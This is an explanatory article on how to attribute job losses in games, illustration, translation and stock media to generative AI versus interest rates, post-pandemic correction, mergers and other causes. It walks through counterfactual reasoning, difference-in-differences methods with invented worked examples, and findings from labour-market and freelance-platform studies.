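# Did generative AI cause the job losses in creative industries since 2022?

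## Creative job losses since 2022 and what attribution to AI means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. Easy-to-use versions reached the general public in 2022, and since then many people in the creative industries have lost jobs, commissions and income. Debate over the cause often focuses on video games, illustration, translation and stock media (ready-made photographs, drawings and clips that libraries license to many customers). In the same few years, interest rates also rose, the pandemic boom ended and companies merged, so AI may account for much, little or none of any particular loss.

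### Who is employed and who is freelance

Games is the only one of the four fields in which most people hold staff jobs. The *2025 Game Industry Salary Report* (2025) from the Game Developers Conference, an annual industry gathering, surveyed 562 US professionals in July 2025 and found that 74% of those in work had a single full-time position, while about a tenth were freelancers or contractors. A 2025 survey of game developers by JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, found that 56% were employed full-time and 18% were self-employed or freelance. Because most workers are on staff, a studio that cuts costs usually has to dismiss somebody, and a dismissal has a date and is often announced publicly.

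Illustrators mostly work for themselves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* profile gives a self-employment rate of 58% for the wider group that includes them. In the UK, Creative PEC's *Creative Freelancers Policy Brief* (2026) puts the rate at 86% among artists, compared with 28% for the creative workforce as a whole. The US Bureau counts illustrators together with painters and sculptors in a category of 28,900 jobs, which makes it difficult to see what has happened to illustration in particular.

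Translation is harder to classify. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* profile lists 73,900 jobs in 2025, only 28% of them self-employed, but that figure combines translators with interpreters, many of whom work for schools and hospitals. In the European Language Industry Survey, ELIS (2025), however, translation companies reported that they outsource about 60% of their business, and only 3% of them did everything in-house. A translator may therefore depend on a few agencies without being employed by any of them.

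Stock media is the extreme case. About 67% of American photographers are self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers* profile, though most of them do not make their living from stock libraries. Getty Images, one of the largest libraries, had about 1,700 employees in April 2026, of whom just over 115 were staff photographers and videographers, according to its *Modern Slavery Statement* (2026). Getty Images (2026) reported in its annual results that it distributes the work of more than 600,000 content creators. If customers stop licensing those creators' pictures, the creators' royalties shrink without Getty having to dismiss any of them.

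Outside games, then, the typical loss is a commission that a freelancer never receives. The client may never have contacted the illustrator, so neither side has anything to report. Official statistics are poorly suited to measuring these losses because payroll surveys leave out the self-employed, and household surveys generally count a freelancer as employed in any week with some paid work, even if half the usual clients have gone. Layoff tallies are therefore most informative about games and provide very little information about the other three fields.

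### When the tools arrived

Researchers need a date on which to divide "before" from "after", and the right date differs by field.

| Date | Release | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google adopts neural machine translation | Machine drafts good enough for a translator to correct |
| April to August 2022 | DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion | Finished-looking pictures from a short description |
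| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Writing, translation and code from a free chat page |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, Adobe Firefly | Better text; image generation from a major design-software company |
| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT | Pictures from the same chat page as text |
| December 2024 | Public release of Sora | Short video clips |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Programs that an AI agent writes and tests over many steps |
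| March 2025 | New image generator in ChatGPT | Readable lettering and edits to an existing picture |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | Video with matching sound |
| January 2026 | Project Genie | Short, explorable, game-like worlds |

Capable machine translation had been available for six years before ChatGPT. Many translators were already doing post-editing, which means reviewing and correcting a machine's draft, usually for less money than a fresh translation. A study that measures changes from November 2022 can capture only what ChatGPT and its successors added to that earlier change. For illustrators, the natural starting point is summer 2022, a few months before most people had heard of generative AI.

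Adoption can also lag years behind a tool's release. About eight years after neural machine translation appeared, language companies reported in the ELIS survey that they used machine translation in half of their projects, up ten percentage points in one year. A study that covers only the first months after a release may therefore find a small effect that later grows.

### What counts as a loss caused by AI

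Attributable job loss is the gap between the work people have and the work they would have had if generative AI had not arrived, all else equal. That second quantity is the counterfactual. If $Y_1$ stands for the work that exists and $Y_0$ for the counterfactual, the attributable loss is

$$\text{Attributable loss} = Y_0 - Y_1$$

Researchers can count $Y_1$ in principle, but they can never observe $Y_0$, so every figure for jobs lost to AI relies on an estimate of $Y_0$, even if that estimate is unstated. AI can cause losses even in a line of work that is growing. If commissions rose by 2% but would have risen by 10% without image generators, illustrators are worse off because of AI. A line of work can also collapse with no loss attributable to AI, if it would have collapsed anyway.

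Under this definition, the shares of job losses attributed to different causes need not add up to 100% when the causes interact. Suppose a studio dismisses ten concept artists because credit is expensive and because image generators let the remaining staff cover the work. If the studio would have kept all ten had credit been cheap or had image generators not existed, then all ten losses are attributable to interest rates and all ten are also attributable to AI. People who blame AI and people who blame the economy can therefore both be right about the same losses.

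The gap is also a net figure. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that a technology that replaces people in some tasks can also lower prices, and that employment may grow if customers respond by buying much more. New tasks can also appear, such as post-editing, which is paid work even if many translators would rather have the work it displaced.

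The most familiar way AI can reduce creative employment is direct substitution, in which a client or employer uses AI for work they would have paid a person to do. For example, a small publisher might generate a book cover instead of hiring an illustrator. Another is crowd-out, in which AI-made goods take buyers or attention from human-made goods in the same market. A photographer may sell fewer licences for a sunset picture when the same image library offers thousands of generated sunsets, even though no customer decided to replace that photographer.

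The hardest job losses to trace are those AI causes indirectly, by drawing away capital or hardware or by changing expectations, rather than by doing the work itself. In a comment printed in GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), a senior game programmer in India complained that investors want their returns quickly so that they can "funnel it into the current fad (genAI)". The programmer also blamed a pandemic boom that managers mistook for a permanent one, and the acquisition spree that followed. This is one person's opinion and can't show how widespread such losses are, but it illustrates how hard it can be to separate the causes even within one company.

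No single method detects all of these channels. Comparing illustrators with programmers, for example, can reveal direct substitution in illustration, but it misses the losses when investors move money out of games altogether, because both groups lose work.

### Which outcome a study measures

"Job loss" in a headline may refer to several outcomes. In a layoff, a worker loses a position they already hold. Hiring can also fall without layoffs, when a company does not replace people who leave. A job post shows an intention to hire and may lead to several hires or none, while a contract on a freelance platform shows that a client and a worker reached an agreement. Hours measure how much people work, and earnings depend on both the amount of work and its price. Output, such as the number of images for sale, can rise steeply while people's share of the work declines.

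Language companies' answers to the ELIS survey show why the choice of measure matters. Most of the direct harm they reported from AI came from clients outsourcing less or paying lower rates for post-editing. A count of contracts would reflect the drop in outsourcing, but the lower rates would appear only in earnings. A headcount can also miss changes in the work itself. *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), from the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the following year's edition of the survey on language professionals moving from "pure production" towards a wider range of services, including consultancy. Most statistics would still count someone who makes that move as a linguist.

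The answer can also depend on which outcome a study measures. The economist Christos Makridis compared US artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with those that are less exposed, and summarised the results for the Association for Cultural Economics International in 2026. Earnings did not clearly fall in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. Employment estimates were unstable, though some suggested weaker growth in the more exposed occupations. Hours responded more clearly than pay. Makridis points out that employers can change staffing and contracts before wages adjust. Steady average pay among those still working is therefore weak evidence that no one has lost work.

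### Comparing groups to estimate the counterfactual

The most common way to estimate the missing $Y_0$ is difference-in-differences. Researchers take a group that the new tool should affect and a comparison group that it should not, and they compare the change in one with the change in the other over the same period:

$$\text{Effect} = (\text{exposed}_{\text{after}} - \text{exposed}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{comparison}_{\text{after}} - \text{comparison}_{\text{before}})$$

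Take an invented freelance platform. Posts for illustrators fall from 1,000 to 700 a month, while posts in a comparison group fall from 1,000 to 850. The raw fall in illustration is 30%. But the comparison group lost 15% with no help from image generators, so without them illustration posts would presumably have fallen to 850 too. The estimated effect is 700 posts against an expected 850:

$$\frac{0.70}{0.85} - 1 \approx -18\%$$

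AI accounts for 150 of the 300 lost illustrator posts, or half. Subtracting the comparison group's change in posts from the illustrators' change gives the same answer, $(700 - 1{,}000) - (850 - 1{,}000) = -150$, but only because both groups started at 1,000. If the comparison group had fallen from 10,000 to 8,500, also a 15% drop, the same subtraction would have wrongly implied that AI added 1,200 illustrator posts. Researchers therefore usually compare percentage changes or logarithms when the groups differ in size.

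With many occupations and many months, they put the same comparison into a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,(\text{Exposed}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for occupation $i$ in month $t$, often in logarithms. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for permanent differences between occupations, $\lambda_t$ accounts for anything that affects all occupations equally in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the estimated effect.

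This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without the event. That assumption can fail if there is a confounder, which is something other than AI that also changes jobs and is correlated with exposure to AI or with the timing of its arrival. For example, if advertisers cut their budgets in 2023 and illustrators depend on advertising more than the comparison group does, illustration posts might have fallen to 800 without any AI. The true effect would then be −12.5%, and the study would have overstated it. The study could also understate the effect if AI took some work from the comparison group. If that group would have stood at 950 without AI, and illustration would have followed the same path, the true effect on illustrators is about −26%.

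No one can test this assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the release. Researchers instead check whether the groups moved together before the release. In an event study, they replace the single $\beta$ with a separate estimate for each month, relative to the last month before the release, and plot the results. Estimates that stay near zero until the release and move away from zero afterwards are reassuring. If the estimates were already falling a year before the release, something else caused that decline.

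Estimates for periods before the event cannot conclusively show whether the parallel trends assumption holds. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that these estimates should equal zero if trends are parallel throughout. But *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes that strong version of the assumption from a weaker one, which restricts trends only after the event. The weaker version is enough to estimate the effect, but an estimate near zero for 2021 cannot establish that it holds in 2023. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) shows that in a standard event-study regression, the earlier estimates can differ from zero even when trends are parallel, if the effect varies across groups. This problem is more serious when groups gain access to a tool at different times than when the tool is released worldwide at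 once.

### Exposure indices and their blind spot

To decide which occupations belong in the exposed group, many economists use an exposure index, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most indices begin with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and abilities. According to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the index by Felten and co-authors combines expert assessments of progress in areas such as image recognition and language modelling with crowd workers' judgements of how closely each area relates to human abilities. It then weights those abilities by their importance in each occupation. Eloundou and co-authors had ChatGPT judge whether generative AI could carry out individual O\*NET tasks.

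These indices measure technical feasibility, so a high score does not mean that anyone has lost work. They leave out cost, law and social acceptance, which determine whether a company adopts a tool. They also become outdated. An influential 2017 index by Frey and Osborne treated creative intelligence as a barrier to automation, a judgement that the review now questions.

A further weakness is that an index built for language models doesn't measure exposure to image generators. It rates occupations by the tasks a text system can perform or assist. For an illustrator, those include correspondence, invoices and perhaps a written brief, but not the drawing itself, which Midjourney and Stable Diffusion can imitate. Illustrators may therefore get a low score and end up in the comparison group. Suppose that chatbots cause posts for writers to fall from 1,000 to 700, and image generators cause the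 same fall for illustrators. A study that uses illustrators as the comparison group will report an effect of zero, although AI has harmed both groups. Makridis used the Eloundou index, which he describes as a ranking and "not an automation rate". His results on pay concern artists' exposure to language models, so they don't show how image generators affected illustrators.

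## Interest rates, the pandemic boom and mergers as rival explanations

Higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and mergers each reduce employment in a different way, so each should leave a different pattern of job losses. Researchers who attribute losses to AI therefore have to show that the pattern fits AI better than it fits these other causes.

### How higher interest rates cost creative jobs

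The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main interest rate to almost zero in March 2020 and left it there for two years. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* page lists eleven rises between March 2022 and July 2023, which took the target range from 0–0.25% to 5.25–5.50%. The range was 3.75–4.00% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The first cut came in September 2024, and by December 2025 the range was down to 3.50–3.75%. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2026) of 16 September announced a rise to 3.75–4.00%, the first in three years, and Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reported no change in late October.

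Expensive credit does most harm where the money comes back late. Suppose a studio can make a game for 90 million dollars that will bring in 100 million dollars four years from now. At an interest rate of $r$, the value of that income today, in millions of dollars, is

$$PV = \frac{100}{(1+r)^4}$$

At an interest rate of 0.25%, this is worth 99 million dollars today, so the game is worth making. At 5% it is worth 82 million, and an investor would do better to buy government bonds. The higher rate alone leads the studio to drop the project and dismiss the team.

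Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of them, reacts especially strongly to interest rates. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, noted that it had grown by 20% a year from 2012 to 2021 and fallen by 30% a year since 2022. Their main estimate is that an unexpected rate rise of one percentage point reduces venture capital by about 25% over the next one to three years, and research and development spending by 1% to 3%. In Europe, where the central bank raised rates from 0% to 4.5% in 2022 and 2023, *Beyond the short run* (2025) found that firms cut innovation spending by 20% on average and that the cuts lasted.

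These estimates can't simply be scaled up to the 5.25-point rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, because a 25% fall per point would imply an impossible total fall of 131%. According to Chicago Booth, the American estimates rest on rate changes between 1969 and 2007, and Employ America describes the venture capital figure as imprecise. The estimates support the direction and rough importance of the effect, but they don't show how many concept artists lost their jobs.

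Higher interest rates can reduce work for freelance illustrators because many of their clients rely on investors. A start-up that fails to raise money won't commission drawings for its website. Employ America estimates that the effect of a rate change on innovation peaks two to three years later, so work that disappeared in 2025 could still be a consequence of the rises of 2022 and 2023, even though rates had been falling for months.

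### The pandemic boom and its correction

Lockdowns raised demand for things people could do at home, including games, while near-zero interest rates made expansion cheap. Many companies hired as though the growth would continue. When customers went out again, those companies had more staff than their sales could support.

If layoffs are a correction for over-hiring during the pandemic, they should stop once staffing returns to its earlier trend. Suppose a studio had 100 staff in 2019 and was growing by 5% a year. On that trend it would have had about 116 staff in 2022. If it hired up to 150 and then cut back to 116, the correction accounts for all 34 lost jobs. If it cut to 90, something else must explain the other 26. These figures depend on the trend chosen, because someone who expects the studio to return to its 2019 size will attribute more of the loss to the correction. Staffing may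 also fall below the trend temporarily if managers cut too deeply and rehire later.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this kind of calculation for the US workforce as a whole. They used payroll records from the company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models with the fifth least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30 points by June 2026. By November 2022, the pandemic gain had been reversed and the gap was back to its old level. That reversal accounts for 13 points of the loss, but not for the 17 that came afterward.

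That is fairly good evidence that a correction doesn't fully explain the job losses among young office workers. It doesn't show whether the same is true for illustrators, because the payroll records leave out freelancers and most of the exposed occupations aren't creative. The authors call their results descriptive rather than causal.

Zoeller (2026), in *The Video Game Industries Very Dark Night*, argues that games lost investors because the industry's long period of growth ended, which is different from a return to trend. Zoeller gives AI only a secondary role. If Zoeller is right, lower interest rates alone will not bring the investors back.

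### What mergers do to jobs

After a merger, the new owner has two finance departments, two marketing teams and perhaps two games aimed at the same players. Companies often buy a competitor partly to save money by removing these duplicates. Job cuts usually follow within months of the deal closing, as they did at Microsoft after it bought the games publisher Activision Blizzard in October 2023. If the buyer borrowed to pay for the deal, interest payments give it another reason to cut jobs.

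A merger can hurt freelancers even if nobody dismisses them. When two publishers that used to bid for the same illustrator merge, the illustrator has less room to refuse a low fee. The same applies to photographers if two image libraries merge, as Getty Images and Shutterstock agreed to do in January 2025.

Attributing every job cut at a merged company to the merger would overstate the effect of mergers, because owners often sell companies that are already struggling. Without the deal, such a company might have cut jobs anyway, or closed. A fairer estimate would compare merged companies with similar ones that nobody bought. Mergers also depend partly on interest rates, because higher rates make acquisitions harder to finance and the resulting debt harder to repay.

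### Tax, advertising, strikes and offshoring

US tax law changed in 2022, the same year the image generators arrived. Until the end of 2021, a company could deduct its research and development costs from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From 2022, Section 174 of the tax code required it to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. It could deduct 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025, *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*). The rule covers software development (PwC, 2025), so it matters to game studios.

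A studio that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States would have had no profit to tax under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $1 million in the first year and would owe the 21% corporate tax on the other $9 million, or $1.89 million. It could deduct the rest in later years, but it would need the cash immediately.

Cowx and colleagues measured the response by comparing public companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which came under the rule first, with companies whose year ended between September and November and which were still exempt. Research spending fell by 4.5% on average and by 11.6% among the most research-intensive companies. Companies that operated only in the United States and companies short of cash made larger cuts. The design is convincing, but it measures spending rather than jobs. Quartz reported that the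 rule contributed to a wave of mass technology layoffs, which is plausible, but the number of layoffs can't be calculated from these figures.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research on 4 July 2025, and eligible small businesses could apply it retroactively to 2022, according to the National Science Foundation's *Section 174 updates* page. Any harm from losing the deduction should therefore have started to ease by late 2025. That harm should also have fallen mostly on companies that do research or write software in the United States, so it would have reached an illustrator only through a client with less money to spend.

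Advertising spending affects illustrators, photographers and copywriters more directly. Companies can cut their advertising budgets within weeks, and commissions for campaigns disappear with them. The advertising market was weak just as generative AI tools appeared. Meta, which earns almost all its revenue from advertising, had its first annual fall in revenue in 2022.

The Hollywood strikes had much clearer dates. Film and television writers stopped work from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and actors from 14 July to 9 November. Productions shut down, which halted much of the work for concept artists, effects studios and other suppliers. Losses from a strike should mostly reverse once filming resumes, although some small suppliers may have closed by then. The strikes weren't wholly separate from AI, because both unions were demanding limits on its use.

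Offshoring, or moving work to a country with lower wages, is the hardest of these four to distinguish from AI because both affect many of the same tasks, those a worker can do on a computer and send over the internet. The useful difference is that offshoring should raise employment in the country that receives the work. Section 174 of the US tax code gave US companies little reason to send research abroad. According to Dean Dorton, an accounting firm, companies had to deduct foreign research costs over 15 years, and the 2025 reform restored the immediate deduction only for domestic research.

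### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Timing | Occupations | Firms or clients | Countries | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, with delays of up to several years | Those that depend on investment or credit | Start-ups, indebted firms, firms whose profits lie far ahead | Follows each central bank | Eases after rates fall |
| Post-pandemic correction | As lockdown demand fades | Those that grew most in 2020 and 2021 | Those that hired most | Wherever the boom occurred | Stops near the old trend |
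| Consolidation | Mostly after a deal closes | Duplicated roles and projects | Merged firms and their suppliers | Wherever those firms operate | Cuts end, but the roles stay closed |
| Section 174 | From the 2022 tax year | Research and software | Domestic firms, especially those short of cash | United States | From the second half of 2025 |
| Weak advertising | Follows advertising budgets | Commercial illustration, photography, copywriting | Agencies, media, consumer brands | Follows each advertising market | Returns with the budgets |
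| 2023 strikes | May to November 2023 | Film and television work | Studios and suppliers | United States and places that host its productions | Within months of the settlements |
| Offshoring | Gradual | Work that people can deliver online | Firms in high-wage countries | Losses in some, gains in others | Unlikely while wage gaps last |
| AI substitution | After a tool can do the task, then growing as tools improve | Follows tasks | Firms and clients that adopt AI | Wherever clients use the tools | Unlikely; losses may deepen |

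The broad decline in hiring for jobs exposed to AI seems to have begun too early for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to have started it. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that US job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. Both work at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, also found an early decline. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that postings for exposed jobs began to diverge from others before 2022.

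If the job losses began before 2022, they started too early for either ChatGPT or the interest rate rises to be the original cause. The end of the pandemic boom fits that timing better.

The timing test is much weaker for illustrators, because the first rate rise came only weeks before the first of the main image generators. A fall in commissions in autumn 2022 would fit either explanation. Expectations make the timing even harder to interpret, since a publisher may stop looking for a staff artist before image generators are good enough if it thinks they soon will be.

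### How a confounder produces a false AI effect

On the invented platform from the previous section, illustration posts fell from 1,000 a month to 700, compared with the 850 expected from the comparison group's trend. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect was therefore about −18%.

Suppose instead that illustrators are more sensitive to interest rates, because more of their clients are start-ups and advertisers. Without AI, their posts would have fallen to 750. The true effect is then

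$$\frac{700}{750} - 1 \approx -7\%$$

AI accounts for 50 lost posts instead of 150. The original estimate combined two different things:

$$\underbrace{\frac{0.70}{0.85}}_{\text{estimate}} = \underbrace{\frac{0.70}{0.75}}_{\text{AI}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.75}{0.85}}_{\text{extra rate sensitivity}}$$

The first factor on the right is a 7% fall and the second is a 12% fall. A larger sample, even one with a million more job posts, would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

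In the regression, the month term $\lambda_t$ removes only what interest rates do to everyone. The extra effect on sensitive occupations needs a term of its own:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,(\text{Exposed}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \gamma\,(\text{Sensitive}_i \times \text{Rate}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

A study that doesn't control for sensitivity to interest rates will overstate the harm from AI if the occupations exposed to AI are also the rate-sensitive ones, and understate it if they are less rate-sensitive than other occupations.

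In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. When they ignored interest rates, AI-exposed occupations seemed to have a large and highly significant increase in risk after ChatGPT. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the ChatGPT effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation.

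This shows how easily the choice of November 2022 as a cutoff can create an apparent AI effect, but it is weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Interest rates were mostly low before ChatGPT and have been much higher since, so it is hard for a statistical model to separate the effects of the two, and the interest-rate term may absorb some harm that AI caused. Unemployment claims also miss most freelancers and many new graduates.

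Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a different method to account for interest rates and got a different answer. They added to their comparison of young workers a separate measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. The estimated fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9% to 17.8%. On this measure, jobs more exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, reacts strongly to rates but has little exposure to AI.

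Both sides of this dispute rely on Böck, Zörner and Zens (2020), *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market*, which found that rate shocks fall hardest on workers whose tasks are easy to automate or offshore. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite this as evidence that AI exposure and rate sensitivity go together, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the underlying data to show that they don't. One likely reason they disagree is that, before 2020, "easy to automate" described routine work better than writing or design. No good measure of rate sensitivity exists for illustrators, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the one they used mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

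When they controlled for remote work and education as well as interest rates, the estimate shrank to about −5% and was no longer statistically significant. However, the margin of error, roughly −20% to +10%, still includes the original figure. Controlling for education would also remove part of AI's effect if language models replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at university.

### Comparisons that can separate the causes

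One remedy is to compare occupations within the same industry or the same firm. Dodini and Smith compared them within industries in Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. If high interest rates force a studio to cut 10% of jobs in every occupation, comparing its artists with its accountants removes the effect of that cut. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that when they controlled for each firm's fortunes in this way, the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes probably contributed to the earlier decline. In their August update, the precision of the within-firm estimates varied across samples.

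The method fails if a studio responds to high interest rates by cutting artists first. It also leaves out studios that close, and it can't remove firm-level shocks for a freelancer with thirty clients, because the freelancer doesn't belong to any firm.

Researchers can also rerun the analysis with a false date for the event. If the method finds an "AI effect" before the tool existed, something else is producing it. Sweden suits this placebo test because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) includes both dates in one regression on 4.6 million job advertisements. Relative to others, postings in highly exposed occupations fell by about 12% after the rate rise and by about another 6% after ChatGPT's release, though the second drop could be due to chance. With a different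 exposure index, more of the decline fell in the ChatGPT period, so the test is less decisive than it first appears.

Within Swedish firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was down 5.5% by early 2025 relative to less exposed occupations. A test using July 2022 as a placebo date showed little change until employment fell sharply in 2024 and 2025. This timing points to AI, although the two groups had not moved in parallel before 2022. July 2022 would not work as a placebo date for illustration jobs, because image generators were being released around then.

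Earlier rate rises provide a test without this overlap. The Federal Reserve raised rates by 2.25 points between December 2015 and December 2018, before image generators were a commercial threat. Suppose illustration posts on the invented platform had fallen by 5% relative to the comparison group during those years. If the effect were proportional, a rise of 5.25 points would produce a relative fall of about 12%, about the same as the gap between 850 and 750. Researchers could then subtract this predicted fall from the observed one. But the earlier rise took three years and the later one sixteen months, so the effect may well not be proportional. For translators, neural machine translation already confounds the earlier period.

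*You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, used past monetary shocks to estimate that such shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. AI may explain some of the rest, but so may remote work and changes in education, both of which the paper discusses.

A triple difference adds another comparison. Suppose some clients on the platform forbid AI images, perhaps for legal reasons. Among clients who allow them, illustration posts fall by 30% and comparison posts by 15%. Among clients who forbid them, the falls are 25% and 15%. The second group of clients reveals how much worse illustration does without AI, and dividing one result by the other removes it:

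$$\frac{0.70/0.85}{0.75/0.85} - 1 \approx -7\%$$

This recovers the true effect if higher rates hurt illustration, relative to the comparison group, by the same amount among clients who forbid AI and clients who allow it. If the clients who forbid AI are large companies with plenty of cash, the amounts differ and the estimate is biased again.

The last way to separate AI's effect from that of the rival explanations is to check whether losses are larger where people use AI more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people ask the chatbot Claude to do a task outright, and not in those where they mainly use it for help. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Interest rates wouldn't obviously cause a difference between the two groups of occupations, so that difference is some of the better evidence that AI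 caused job losses.

However, exposure to AI can also be confounded with other factors. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. They regard these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Occupations highly exposed to AI may therefore also have been highly exposed to everything else that affected those sectors.

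A gap that keeps growing isn't conclusive either. The New York Fed's researchers found that the gap in job postings stopped widening after 2023, whereas the payroll data show the gap in young workers' employment widening until June 2026. Both can be true, because the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in an occupation can keep shrinking for about four years after hiring falls, even if hiring then holds steady at the lower level. Each year, an older cohort leaves the age group and a smaller one replaces it.

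### When one cause strengthens another

All these methods try to separate the causes, but the causes often work together. A magazine with a comfortable budget may have no reason to experiment with generated pictures. If high interest rates then shrink that budget, the art director may try an image generator, find the results acceptable and stop commissioning small illustrations. In that case, high interest rates made the magazine adopt AI sooner.

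The invented platform can show the arithmetic. Suppose that expensive credit explains the whole fall to 750, and that image generators would have cost only 10 posts if credit had stayed cheap:

| Illustration posts per month | Without image generators | With image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap credit | 1,000 | 990 |
| Expensive credit | 750 | 700 |

With credit expensive, AI eliminated 50 posts, since the platform would have had 750 without AI but had 700. With image generators available, expensive credit eliminated 290, since the platform would have had 990 if credit had stayed cheap. These losses add up to 340, although the platform lost only 300 posts, because 40 posts are counted in both totals. Those 40 were lost only because both causes were present, like the ten concept artists in the previous section.

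If commissions stay low after interest rates fall, rates could still be a cause, because high rates may have led clients to adopt AI. White (2022), in *Has Monetary Policy Accelerated Job Polarization?*, found that US rate rises cause lasting shifts away from routine work and that rate cuts do little to reverse them. Illustration is hardly routine, but a similar mechanism is easy to imagine. A magazine might adopt an image generator when its budget is tight and keep using it after the budget recovers.

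## Studies of freelance platforms

On freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, clients post small jobs, such as a logo or a product description, and freelancers bid for them. The platforms record posts, bids and payments, so researchers can see a fall in commissions even when nobody has been dismissed. Contracts are also short, so a client who discovers ChatGPT can stop hiring writers within a month, whereas an employer may take years to change its staff. This makes platforms useful for detecting early effects of AI, but published estimates of the loss range from 2% to 50%.

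### How far job posts fell

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted almost 1.4 million jobs that clients posted on a large, unnamed global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. According to their 2024 working paper, they sorted the posts into categories by the skills clients asked for. They then compared "automation-prone" work (writing, software and web development, and engineering) with "manual-intensive" work (data entry, video services and audio services).

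In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing fell by 30%, software and web development by 21% and engineering by 10%. The fall in writing posts appeared under all four statistical methods used, with estimates ranging from 21% to 32%.

The researchers also measured how often people searched Google for "ChatGPT" together with the name of a task. A rise of one standard deviation in those searches was associated with an 8% fall in job posts. This supports AI as the cause, since higher interest rates would be unlikely to make people search for "ChatGPT writing". But with so few categories, it is hard to separate the effect of search interest from other differences between types of work, such as writing and data entry.

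Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues divided freelance work into finer categories in *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), which covers more than 3 million job posts from about a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, summarises the results in *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* Demand for writers of "About Us" pages fell by 50%. Demand for translation fell by 30% for Western languages and by around 20% for others.

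An "About Us" page is short and generic, and a client can quickly tell whether a chatbot's version is good enough. Broader categories also include work that chatbots do badly, so their average falls are smaller. The same study found that demand rose by 24% for machine-learning skills and nearly tripled for chatbot development, and that freelance demand as a whole increased. The falls in writing and translation were therefore not part of a general collapse in freelancing.

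Demirci and colleagues left translation out because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. The 20% to 30% falls in translation may therefore be partly due to those older tools.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, a paper they have since revised, looked at freelancers' bids as well as clients' posts. They grouped 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023 into 1,082 small markets, each requiring similar skills. They then used an exposure index for language models to compare more exposed markets with less exposed ones, leaving image work for a separate analysis. Posts in the more exposed markets fell by 22%, while bids fell by only 17%. The average number of bids per job rose by 14%. (The paper reads these percentages directly from logarithms. An exact conversion puts the fall in posts at 20%.)

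A writer on the platform therefore had fewer jobs to bid for and more rivals for each one. Liu and colleagues suggest that freelancers kept bidding despite the lower chance of winning because AI also helped them finish jobs faster. Demirci and colleagues found a similar increase in competition, with about 9% more bids per post, among employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. Those employers also offered budgets about 6% higher, perhaps because the simplest jobs had gone.

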